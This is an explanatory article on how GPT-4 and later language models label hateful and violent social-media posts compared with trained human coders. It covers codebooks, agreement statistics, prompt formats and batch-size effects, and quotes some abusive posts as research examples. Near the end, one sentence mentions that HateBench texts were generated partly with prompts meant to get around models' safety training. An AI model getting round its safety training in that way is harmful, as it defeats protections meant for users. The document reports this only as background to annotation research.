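# GPT-4 as an annotator of harmful social-media language, compared with trained human coders

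## Coding posts against a codebook, and how GPT-4 came to do it

Content analysis is a method of social research in which people sort texts, images or broadcasts into categories by written rules and count the items in each. Researchers use it to estimate how much abuse there is on a social network and whom it targets. Platforms do similar work when they moderate content, but they follow their own policies instead of a research codebook.

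For most of the method's history, people labelled the posts. Software classifiers could take over only after learning from large sets of posts that people had already labelled. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, don't need these labelled sets because they can follow instructions in ordinary language. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-documented example of a language model labelling harmful posts, although newer models have since overtaken it.

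### Codebooks and trained coders

A codebook defines each label, with examples and rulings on borderline cases. Much of it covers details that a short definition omits. In *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content*, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) started from the working definition of antisemitism of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. That definition refers to classic stereotypes about Jews without listing them, so the researchers wrote an annex of alleged character traits, physical caricatures, supposed crimes, stock phrases and symbols.

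They also had to settle how to read a tweet. Coders disregard intent because they can rarely know it. A bot that posts random lines of Shakespeare, for example, can spread an antisemitic message that nobody intended. A bare link to antisemitic material counts as antisemitic, but the same link does not if a sarcastic comment makes the user's disagreement clear. The annex grew out of a preliminary study in which the coders discussed the tweets they had classified differently.

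Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, where all coders apply the same rules, from descriptive annotation, where coders give their own views and the researcher wants to see the spread of opinion. Coding against a codebook is prescriptive. Disagreement between coders therefore points to a mistake or a gap in the rules, and it makes sense to ask whether a model follows the rules as well as a person does.

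In *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) describe a fairly standard way to train coders. Coders practise on material that resembles the study's posts but won't be part of the study, until they agree with one another. Then at least two of them label the study's posts independently, and at least one should be someone who did not write the codebook. This double labelling tests the codebook more than the coders. If two coders who share only the written rules choose the same labels, another team using those rules probably will too. The labels can still be wrong, because two observers may share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*.

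The antisemitism study illustrates what coders have to learn in training beyond the rules. Its coders were graduate students who had taken classes on antisemitism and undergraduates from a course on researching it in social media. Two coders labelled each of two random samples of tweets from 2018. Among 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a word beginning with it, one coder marked 31 as antisemitic or probably antisemitic and the other marked 21. Among 247 tweets containing "Israel", the counts were 31 and 23. The estimated rate of antisemitism in the first sample is therefore 18% or 12%, depending on the coder.

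The coders disagreed mostly because one of them lacked context or had stopped paying attention, and seldom because they interpreted the definition differently. One coder labelled a tweet from the Middle East Media Research Institute, which tracks antisemitism in the region's media, as antisemitic. The other recognised that the tweet reported a politician's talk to criticise it. Two coders disagreed about a tweet from a Syrian news site because only one of them had opened the linked article, which contained the antisemitic trope.

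In a third tweet, a user wrote only that a neighbourhood and its school had a large Jewish population. The user was replying to a complaint that the media had ignored the Parkland school shooter's racism, and one coder took the tweet to hint at a Jewish cover-up. Judging by the user's other tweets, the user more likely meant that the shooter had chosen a school with many Jewish pupils.

Jikeli and colleagues conclude that coders need thorough training in the definition, broad knowledge of debates on Twitter, and the diligence to follow links and threads. They also let coders record when they disagreed with the definition on a tweet, which kept personal opinions out of the label.

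### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a human coder and a model label the same 100 posts, with these invented results:

| | Human: abusive | Human: not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: abusive | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Model: not abusive | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The human's labels serve here as the reference labels, the standard for scoring the model. Precision is the share of posts the model called abusive that the human also called abusive, which is 20 of 35, or 0.57. Recall is the share of posts the human called abusive that the model also found, which is 20 of 25, or 0.80. The 15 posts that only the model called abusive are cases of over-flagging, and they lower precision.

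F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures, 2 × 0.57 × 0.80 / (0.57 + 0.80) = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by labeling every post abusive. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. The F1 for "not abusive" in the table is 0.86, so the macro-F1 is 0.76.

All these scores assume that the human is right. Agreement measures treat the two sides as equals. Human and model gave the same label to 80 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.80, but luck accounts for part of that. The human calls 25% of posts abusive and the model 35%. If each handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "abusive" on 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the posts and "not abusive" on 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875, which adds up to a chance agreement of 0.575. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the pair achieved:

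kappa = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

Kappa's correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when abuse is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme example in which only one post in a batch of 100 is hateful. One coder finds it, and the other labels the whole batch harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0. Critics of kappa object that two careful coders can get a poor score when nearly all the posts fall into one category. Lacy and colleagues advise researchers to publish the raw agreement as well.

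Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of coders, ordered scales and data with missing labels (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*). It estimates chance agreement from all the coders' labels pooled together, whereas kappa uses each coder's labels separately, so alpha is not strictly a generalisation of kappa. The difference is often tiny. For example, alpha for the table above is also 0.53. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on labels with an alpha above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

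Trained coders often fall short of that level of agreement on hateful language. Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, took unusual care in coding 6,941 tweets. All eight of their coders had taken a university course on antisemitism or done research on it. A coder who marked a tweet as antisemitic had to pick the section of the definition that applied before moving on, and the group met every week to discuss hard cases. Kappa between the two coders of each tweet was still only 0.66.

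The coders then discussed every disagreement about whether a tweet was antisemitic, resolved almost all of them, and dropped the rest. Lacy and colleagues warn against this step because discussion brings personal bias into the data, and prefer to settle disputed labels at random. But the coders in this project traced their disputes to fatigue, missing context and oversights, and a random draw would leave such a mistake in place half the time. Discussion seems the better choice when the aim is correct labels. It also means that a model scored on this set has to meet a standard that single coders often missed on their first pass.

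### Experts and crowd workers

A trained coder has learned to apply a particular codebook, and an expert also knows the subject. A crowd worker does short labelling tasks online for pay, usually with little or no training. *Latent Hatred* (2021), a collection of tweets with veiled hate, used a five-question test to qualify its crowd workers.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes keyword-spotting as the typical weakness of untrained workers, who react to an offensive word without working out how the post uses it. It cites *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) for the finding that crowd workers agree with each other less than experts do, and adds that crowd workers may call more posts hateful.

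How much disagreement between coders matters depends on the question. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German TikTok, pairs of crowd workers reached an average kappa of only 0.47. Taking the majority vote removed much of the noise in their individual labels. When an expert relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the workers' answers, the expert agreed with the majority vote at 0.73.

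Crowd workers agree less on finer distinctions. When *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) asked them to name the type of misogyny in a tweet, their agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.086). The *Latent Hatred* project left such distinctions to experts. Three crowd workers per tweet first chose between explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate, and the experts then sorted the implicit cases into detailed categories.

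### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as coders

Crowd workers were therefore the obvious people for a language model to replace, and the best-known early study compared ChatGPT with them. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) took 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of which three trained political science students had labelled for an earlier project. They gave the same codebook to experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and to ChatGPT, which used gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4's predecessor.

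The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they gave instructions but no labelled examples, whereas a few-shot prompt includes a handful. On average, ChatGPT's agreement with the trained coders' labels was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

The absolute scores were more modest. On the simplest task, deciding whether a text was relevant to a topic, ChatGPT was 59% to 83% accurate across the four datasets. The study also counted only texts on which both trained coders agreed, which probably left out the hardest ones.

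The paper's consistency figures also need care, because they compare two runs of one program with two different people. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% with the randomness turned down, while two trained coders agreed 79% of the time and two crowd workers 56%. Running the program twice is like having one person label the same posts twice. The high agreement shows that the model is consistent, but it could still be misreading a rule the same way every time.

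Gilardi and colleagues scored the model against human labels, so it could not outscore the trained coders. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, avoided this limit by having GPT-4 and human coders guess a politician's party, which is known, from a single Twitter message. On 500 messages from American politicians, half from each party, zero-shot GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83%, and their majority vote was right 86% of the time. Crowd workers averaged 80.4%, and the most common answer among ten of them was right 85.4% of the time.

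Törnberg also asked GPT-4 for a rationale, the stated reason a person or model gives for a label, for some of its answers. One message praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month, and two of the three experts thought its author was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican, and its rationale linked the message to opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations, because the model produces them after the label. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its steps before it answers, but those steps may still not be what produced the label.

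Neither task involved labelling abuse. Gilardi and colleagues' tweets were mostly about content moderation as a political issue, and the labels concerned topic, stance and framing. Törnberg's experts had no codebook, only a short instruction to make an educated guess. Strong results on such tasks do not show whether a model can tell a slur from a report of a slur, a distinction on which the student coders had made mistakes. While other researchers were first testing ChatGPT on hateful and toxic comments, Jikeli and colleagues tried it on a message that criticised a Fox News programme for using antisemitic tropes. ChatGPT identified the tropes correctly but then classified the message itself as antisemitic.

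In August 2023, OpenAI proposed using GPT-4 to label content against a written policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set from the policy without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the policy, rewrite it and repeat the test. OpenAI said that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators, but well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, often by a small margin.

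## Turning a codebook into instructions for the model

A team that wants GPT-4 to label posts usually already has a codebook, but it was written for people. Trained coders also draw on practice sessions and discussions, whereas the model has only the text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for statements about European Union summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached only about 0.43.

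The model can't apply a rule that the coders know but never wrote down. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) simulate a codebook that omits the rule that violent events don't count as protests. Human coders and the model then both count the violent events, and a more accurate model would make the same mistake.

### Definitions and examples

The shortest prompt lists only the names of the labels, such as "hate speech" or "stereotype". This uses few tokens, but the model then applies whatever meanings it learned in training. Full definitions add the codebook's inclusions and exclusions, and often help. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of political event coding in which a detailed codebook raised macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633.

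The gain varies with the task. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on three collections of political texts. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, definitions raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on reports of political violence in Pakistan and from 0.44 to 0.49 on party manifestos, but lowered it slightly on news reports of American protests.

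A better score doesn't prove that the model is following the definitions. To test this, Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions among the labels, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A model that followed the definitions would change its labels to match. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did so for only 11% of the protest reports and kept the original label for 56%. The test is artificial, since a sensible reader might assume a shuffled codebook was a misprint, and larger models may behave differently.

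Mamaev and colleagues ran a more realistic test by replacing one published definition with another. Three recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, and also under paraphrases of a single definition to measure the effect of wording alone. A new definition always changed more labels than a paraphrase did, so the labels depended at least partly on the content of the definition.

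Hate speech was the least sensitive of the six concepts. Perhaps its four definitions overlap, or perhaps the models' built-in concept of hate speech changes little with the prompt. A team whose codebook defines a label differently from its everyday meaning should therefore test the prompt on posts that would be labeled differently under the two meanings.

Experts do not necessarily write the definitions that work best in a prompt. In *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism*, Reuver, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked nine sexism researchers to define sexism. Each participant then discussed the concept with GPT-3.5, picked the best definition it produced, and edited that into a joint version. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, used each of the 27 definitions to label 2,500 texts from five existing datasets.

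| Source of the definition | Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 34 | 0.532 |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | 0.765 |
| Expert and GPT-3.5 together | 111 | 0.762 |

The joint definitions were mostly lightly edited model text, and two were identical to it, so the study provides little evidence about real collaboration. Length alone does not explain the gap, since among the experts' own definitions, the longer ones tended to score worse. Some were hard to apply, such as one that described a view of identity shaped by social beliefs without mentioning sex or gender.

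The gap also depended on the dataset. On one collection of tweets and survey statements, all three kinds of definition scored between 0.81 and 0.83. On a set of Reddit posts, the experts' definitions averaged 0.40 and the model's 0.62. The reference labels came from other teams with their own definitions, two of which covered misogyny or hate speech instead of sexism. An expert whose concept of sexism differed from a team's definition would therefore score badly even if GPT-4o applied the expert's definition perfectly.

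A model can still help draft the codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to draft codebooks from published articles. Each draft set out when the answer is yes, when it is no, which cases are borderline, and which keywords and synonyms fit the label. The researchers then checked every part against the article and corrected it, so that people still decided what the label meant.

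The next choice is whether to add labelled examples. Leaving them out (a zero-shot prompt) saves work and avoids tilting the model towards a few unusual posts, but examples help where a rule is hard to put into words. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 examples for judging how aggressive a tweet was, because that judgement is subjective. Hou gave them only instructions for judging whether the tweet was aimed at someone.

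The choice of examples matters a great deal. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the labelled texts most similar to the one it had to classify, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77 on the Pakistani reports and from 0.40 to 0.55 on the manifestos. Random examples lowered the score in every comparison. But finding similar examples takes a large stock of labelled texts, which zero-shot prompting was meant to avoid.

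Most of the gain also had little to do with the codebook. On the two tasks where examples helped most, a simple program that copied the most common label among the similar texts achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without any language model. Changing the labels on the examples also changed the model's answers. Examples labelled under an earlier version of a codebook can therefore shift the model's answers towards the old rules, so a team that revises a definition should also relabel its examples.

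### Questions and answer options

A prompt can offer all the labels in one question or ask a separate yes/no question about each. A single question is cheaper and suits a codebook in which every post gets exactly one label, because the model can compare similar labels. Separate questions suit labels that can occur together, such as a stereotype and a call to action. The model can then use the full definition of each label and decide on each one separately, but the cost grows with the number of labels, and the answers may contradict one another.

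The format also changes how many posts get a label. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same definitions throughout. Compared with asking the two questions separately, asking them together with offensive language first raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.7 percentage points and the share labelled hateful by 2.3 points. With hate speech first, the hateful share fell by 0.7 points.

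The models differed from one another in ways these averages don't show, and human coders responded differently from the models. Asking human coders both questions together lowered the share of tweets they called offensive by about 6 percentage points. A trial with human coders therefore can't show which format will suit a model.

Runs of the same model with the same prompt format agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the researchers changed the format, including whether the model received tweets one at a time or in batches and whether it had to state its confidence. Repeating a prompt therefore doesn't reveal how much the labels depend on its format. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two defensible formats on the same posts before trusting a count.

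Whatever the format, the instructions need a "none of these" option, because a question that lists only kinds of abuse forces the model to over-flag harmless posts. A separate "cannot tell" option covers posts that lack the information a rule requires, such as a reply that makes no sense without the message it answers.

Models may overuse the "cannot tell" option on hard cases, and Reuver and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose it as little as possible and to explain itself when it did. The "none of these" option needs a clear definition. If the definition is vague, the model can put posts there that belong under another label, or give other labels to posts that belong there. Most posts on an ordinary forum are harmless, so even a small error rate in this category can distort the count of abuse.

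### Context about the forum

The student coders of antisemitic tweets often made mistakes because they lacked context, and a model that sees only the post lacks it too. A prompt can supply the forum's topic, the message that the post answers, and the meaning of local slang. This context matters most when events create new insults, such as "maskhole" in 2020 for people who refused to wear masks.

*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes HateGuard, a system that automates part of this work. Moderators collect 10 to 20 tweets at the start of a new wave of hate. Software extracts possible targets and insults from them and adds any new ones to GPT-4's instructions. In one trial, the software found the target "antimaskers" and the terms "maskhole" and "maskoff" in ten early tweets. The list grew to 39 entries as the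 software processed more tweets.

Models can overlook material in the middle of long prompts. Suzor and Nelson (2024), in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, therefore split Meta's hate speech policy into small steps when they tested GPT-4 on cases that the company's Oversight Board had decided. In this small pilot, GPT-4 came close to the board's decisions and explanations in almost all cases.

Context can also bias the model's labels. Explaining a forum's slang helps the model read a post, but calling the forum hateful gives the model a reason to flag posts that are acceptable under the codebook. It seems safer to describe the forum neutrally and have the model judge each post by the codebook's rules.

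### Asking in steps

HateGuard also breaks the decision into a series of questions. Two of its researchers wrote a codebook in the form of a questionnaire. Coders first record which identities a tweet mentions, such as a race, a religion or a political group, and whether it names an individual. They must then confirm that they have picked a real identity and not an entity such as a government. Next, they answer whether the tweet contains derogatory words and whether those words are directed at the identity or individual. Finally, they consider whether the tweet is mere criticism.

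GPT-4 received a slightly different series of questions from the human coders. It looked for a target, derogatory words and a link between the two, then decided whether the words incited hatred, and gave its conclusion last. The human codebook asks about mere criticism instead of incitement. Each of GPT-4's answers fed into later questions. One tweet joked that a synagogue should use its teenagers as hand-sanitiser dispensers because nobody wanted them around. GPT-4 found an insult directed at an age group but no incitement, and correctly concluded that the tweet was not hate.

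To test the system, crowd workers labelled 4,000 tweets about COVID-19, the attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The two researchers then checked and corrected the labels. HateGuard's results for six kinds of hate, next to those of GPT-4 with a single general prompt, were as follows:

| | General prompt | HateGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83–0.87 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Precision | 0.69–0.82 | 0.92–0.96 |
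| Recall | 0.80–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 |

Most of the improvement is in precision. The general prompt already found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones.

The comparison doesn't show how much the steps contributed, because HateGuard's prompt also included the new targets and insults. Its questions also closely followed the questionnaire used for the reference labels, while the general prompt came from another study. A fairer test would use the same definition and vocabulary in both prompts and change only the steps.

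An invented post shows what such questions can and can't settle: "These officials are parasites. Vote them out." It contains a metaphor, a target that is not a protected group, and a lawful call to action. Under HateGuard's human codebook, a careful coder might answer like this:

| Question | Answer | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which identity does the post mention? | None, because "officials" refers to a job | Choosing "political", which is on the list |
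| Is the target an identity or just an entity? | An entity, like a government | Treating the officials as a political group |
| Are there derogatory words? | Yes, "parasites" | Missing the metaphor |
| Are they directed at an identity? | No, they are directed at officials | Answering yes because the post attacks somebody |
| Is the post mere criticism? | Yes, it attacks people in office and urges voters to remove them | Treating the insult as proof of hate |

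The post is not hate under these rules. GPT-4's version of the questions is riskier for this post because it has no separate check for entities and asks about incitement instead of criticism. A model that classifies the officials as a political identity could mistake "Vote them out" for incitement and label the post as hate. A reviewer could at least use the separate answers to see where the model went wrong. If the post named a nationality instead of officials, the answers about identity and direction would change, and the post could no longer be defended as mere criticism.

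Different questions can produce different verdicts on the same post. Under Hou's codebook, a text is toxic if it is aimed at other people and at least mildly aggressive. An aggressive noun scores one point, and an imperative adds half a point. "Parasites" and "Vote them out" would score 1.5, which counts as intense aggression. The post is aimed at a particular group, so it would be toxic, and the lawful call to vote would have raised its score. Splitting a decision into steps makes a policy easier to apply, but the policy still has to specify whether harsh criticism of officials counts.

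Hou's criteria made human coders more consistent. Two coders who judged 400 tweets without the criteria reached a kappa of 0.52, while two who had them reached 0.75. Part of the difference may come from the coders' backgrounds, since both coders in the second pair were trained linguistics students and one in the first pair studied marketing.

Steps also create more chances for error. If a model answered each of four questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right for only about 81% of posts. Some of those mistakes would leave the final label unchanged, but a wrong answer about the target can cause errors in every later step. The intermediate answers are therefore worth saving and checking against human answers, too.

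### Revising the codebook

OpenAI's procedure of August 2023 uses disagreements between GPT-4 and policy experts to find unclear passages in the policy. In an example from the company's post, described by Search Engine Journal, a human reviewer labelled a text K3, for promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 found no violation of the policy on illicit behaviour. GPT-4's explanation helped the reviewer see which part of the policy was unclear. Once the experts are satisfied with the policy, they can use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model.

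This process appeals to research teams because they can try out a rewritten rule without retraining any coders. But the published steps don't include a test on new posts. Experts who keep rewriting a policy until GPT-4 matches their labels may end up with wording that fits only the examples they labeled. They may also rewrite a clear rule that the model misapplied.

Tai and Li's audit deals with both problems. The researchers first run the model on a set of labelled texts and look for labels with unusually low scores or a large gap between precision and recall. They find out which labels the model confuses, and read five to ten of the affected texts for each pattern. They then assign each error to one of four causes:

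- The rule is clear, and the model misapplied it.
- The reference label is wrong, or similar texts have different labels.
- The codebook is vague or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The codebook doesn't settle the case, and the researchers would have to make a new rule.

Only the third cause leads to a revision. The researchers then test the new wording on texts that played no part in the diagnosis.

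They tried this on two codebooks for political texts, first with Llama-3.3-70B and then with Google's Gemma-4-31B. The codebook for political violence in Pakistan had twelve labels, including "Other". Of the events that belonged under "Other", Llama labelled only 42% correctly and 30% as assassinations. The codebook defined "Other" mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. It also classed a body found with bullet wounds as an assassination, without repeating the requirement that the killer had singled out the victim.

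The researchers wrote positive conditions for "Other" and restored the missing requirement. On new texts, Llama's F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Its F1 for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody had changed that definition. Llama also did poorly on government attacks on civilians, but the researchers did not change that part of the codebook because nearly identical reports had received different reference labels, and no rewording could have matched them all.

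Gemma, like Llama, had trouble separating "Other" from assassinations, and the wording developed with Llama raised Gemma's F1 for "Other" by 0.05. Since both models had trouble with the same passage and the same correction helped both, the fault probably lies in the codebook.

The second codebook, for statements about European summits, contradicted itself. It labeled statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as "Descriptive", meaning that they give nobody credit or blame, but elsewhere it allowed credit for future actions. As a result, Llama labeled too many statements "Descriptive". A clearer rule raised Llama's macro-F1 on new texts from 0.65 to 0.68 but slightly lowered its score for "Descriptive". A codebook for abusive posts could contain a similar conflict if one rule classed every call to action as harmful and another exempted political criticism.

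This time the correction did not transfer well to Gemma, which struggled with the same group of labels but did not make the same gains with the new wording. A revision designed for Gemma raised its F1 for shared credit by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03. A codebook tuned to GPT-4 therefore needs retesting before a team uses it with a later model. Tai and Li also caution that a higher score shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Independent coders would have to apply both versions to establish whether the new wording is clearer to people.

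## How closely the labels match those of trained coders

Early tests of ChatGPT on harmful comments compared it with crowd workers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, asked it whether comments on political news from Reddit, X and YouTube were hateful, offensive or toxic. Its answers matched those of Mechanical Turk workers about 80% of the time, and more consistently on harmless comments than harmful ones. ChatGPT also treated "hateful" and "offensive" as subsets of "toxic", although an earlier study found that human annotators regard the three as distinct.

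Li and colleagues chose crowd labels because researchers often trained moderation software on them. Their result suggests that ChatGPT could replace many crowd workers, but it doesn't show whether a trained coder would accept either set of labels. The 80% also comes from an unusual mix of comments. The team that built the dataset had used a classifier to select comments that were likely to be harmful, so that the workers wouldn't tire of reading harmless text.

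### GPT-4 on an incel forum

Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, compared GPT-4 with two coders who worked from a written manual. They studied incels.is, the largest forum for "incels", or involuntary celibates, who are men who want sexual relationships but feel unable to have them. Many incels blame women for this. The researchers collected more than 6.9 million posts in May 2023 to measure how much violent language the forum contained and whether the amount was growing.

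One of the researchers and a research assistant who knew the field independently labelled a random sample of 3,028 posts. Their manual defined violent language broadly, to include insults as well as threats. Explicit violence is easy to recognise, as when a user writes that he is so ugly he should be killed. Implicit violence relies on sarcasm or allusion, as in a remark that a man looks as if he has just come back from Auschwitz. The coders also recorded whether the violence was directed at an individual, a group or the writer himself. The team excluded posts that the coders marked as unclear, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

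The researchers then developed a prompt for GPT-4. They told it to act as a forum moderator and gave it the categories. Its labels improved when they added that the posts came from an incel forum. They also looked for patterns in the posts that GPT-4 and the coders labeled differently, and asked the model how to improve the prompt. In the final version, they instructed GPT-4 to list the most important words in a post before choosing a label.

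The two human coders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 according to the paper's abstract, or 0.69 according to its results table. The abstract gives GPT-4's best kappa with each coder, 0.54 with the researcher and 0.62 with the assistant, but these scores come from different settings. The setting the team then used for the rest of its posts scored 0.52 with the researcher and 0.61 with the assistant. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which reached only about 0.40 with either coder, but it still agreed with each coder less than they agreed with each other.

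The size of that gap is uncertain. The assistant could discuss ambiguous posts with the research team, which may have brought her labels closer to the researcher's, while GPT-4 had only the prompt. But the team improved the prompt on the same 3,028 posts it used for scoring, so GPT-4 might do worse on posts that weren't used to develop it.

### The effect of batch size

Matter and colleagues sent GPT-4 many posts in each request to save money. The instructions took up about 500 tokens and an average post only about 50, so sending 50 posts together cost roughly a ninth as much per post as sending them one by one. The whole project, including the tests, cost about $66. But the number of posts per request also changed the labels:

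| Posts per request | Non-violent | Explicit violence | Implicit violence | Kappa with researcher | Kappa with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 62% | 26% | 12% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 70% | 21% | 9% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two coders | 70% | 22% | 7% | | |

As the number of posts per batch grew from 10 to 200, the share that GPT-4 labelled implicitly violent fell from 14% to 2%. The share it labelled explicitly violent fell less steeply. In the larger batches, GPT-4 also labelled posts near the end as violent less often, although this trend was not statistically significant.

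Between batches of 10 and 100, GPT-4's agreement with the researcher, measured by kappa, barely changed, while the share of text it labelled as implicit violence more than halved. A team that checked only kappa could have chosen either batch size, but the two would have produced very different amounts of implicit violence. With the same prompt, GPT-4's labels from batches of 10 and batches of 200 had a kappa of only 0.46 with each other, lower than its agreement with either person at batches of 10.

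Matter and colleagues chose batches of 50, mainly because the resulting shares of violent posts came closest to the coders' average. They suggest adjusting batch size to control the model's sensitivity. That seems risky, since matching totals can hide wrong labels. If GPT-4 flags ten harmless posts and misses ten violent ones, the total is still right, but on other posts the two kinds of error may not cancel out. With batches of 50, GPT-4 labelled about 30% of the 3,028 posts as violent. In the full set of 48,639 labelled posts, the share was 21.9%, with 18.1% explicit and 3.8% implicit. The researchers do not explain the difference.

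The coders' average combines two rather different totals. According to the paper, the researcher labelled 66% of posts as violent and the assistant 75%. These must be the shares labelled non-violent, since the table gives the coders' average for non-violent posts as 70%. The researcher therefore labelled about 34% of posts as violent and the assistant about 25%, so the researcher found more violence, contrary to the paper's text.

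### False alarms and missed abuse

Kappa also doesn't show which way a model errs. *Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026) reports the errors in each direction separately for GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap successor to GPT-4. The study used 494 German-language comments from the websites of two Swiss newspapers, including comments that moderators had hidden or deleted. Three experts from the research team labelled every comment independently and agreed on almost 80% (alpha = 0.73). They discussed the rest until they reached a consensus, and the final labels served as the reference.

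Working zero-shot, GPT-4o-mini found 226 of the 238 harmful comments but also flagged 106 of the 256 harmless ones, giving a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.68. Precision would be lower on a forum with less abuse. If 50 of every 1,000 comments were harmful, a model with the same error rates would find about 48 of them and flag about 393 harmless ones, so only about one flagged comment in nine would be harmful.

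The researchers also compared GPT-4o-mini with five groups of people, using the majority label of three coders from each group. Only the trained research assistants beat the model, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.79. When the task also required separating hate speech, which attacks people as members of a protected group, from other toxic comments, the assistants scored 0.71 and the model 0.65. The model correctly labelled only 83 of 148 hate speech comments.

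The assistants did well as a group even though they often disagreed with one another. Their alpha on whether a comment was harmful was only 0.51, compared with 0.46 for volunteers from an activist organisation and 0.08 for crowd workers from the company Appen. The assistants' majority vote probably evened out many individual errors, as the crowd workers' vote did in the TikTok study.

Umansky and colleagues then tested whether human labels could correct the model's over-flagging. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, or trained it further, each time using 100 or 250 comments labelled by a single group. Only the research assistants' labels reliably helped. The best fine-tuned models reached an F1 of 0.83 on harmful comments and 0.71 on the finer distinction, about the same as the assistants. Nearly all the gain came from fewer false alarms.

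Compared with the experts, the activists rarely flagged a harmless comment but missed many harmful ones, and their labels led the model to do the same. Its precision rose, but its recall fell so far that its F1 dropped below the zero-shot score. Labels from volunteers in a citizen science project barely changed the model.

A small set of careful labels therefore seems more useful than a large set of cheap ones. But 250 comments are more than half of the collection, and Umansky and colleagues do not say whether they left those comments out of the test. If the test included them, some of the improvement could come from the model having already seen the answers.

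Over-flagging was also the more common error in a newer model. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel HateBench, a collection of about 7,800 texts about 34 identity groups. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and made the opposite mistake on 270. The researchers then labelled 900 new texts themselves and found 58 errors of the first kind and 19 of the second.

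Accuracy varied with the group the text was about. F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people. Language models wrote all of the HateBench texts, some in response to prompts designed to get around their safety training. Some of the texts are profane or incoherent without being hateful. The error rates may therefore be quite different on real posts, although the errors were in the same direction as on the Swiss comments.

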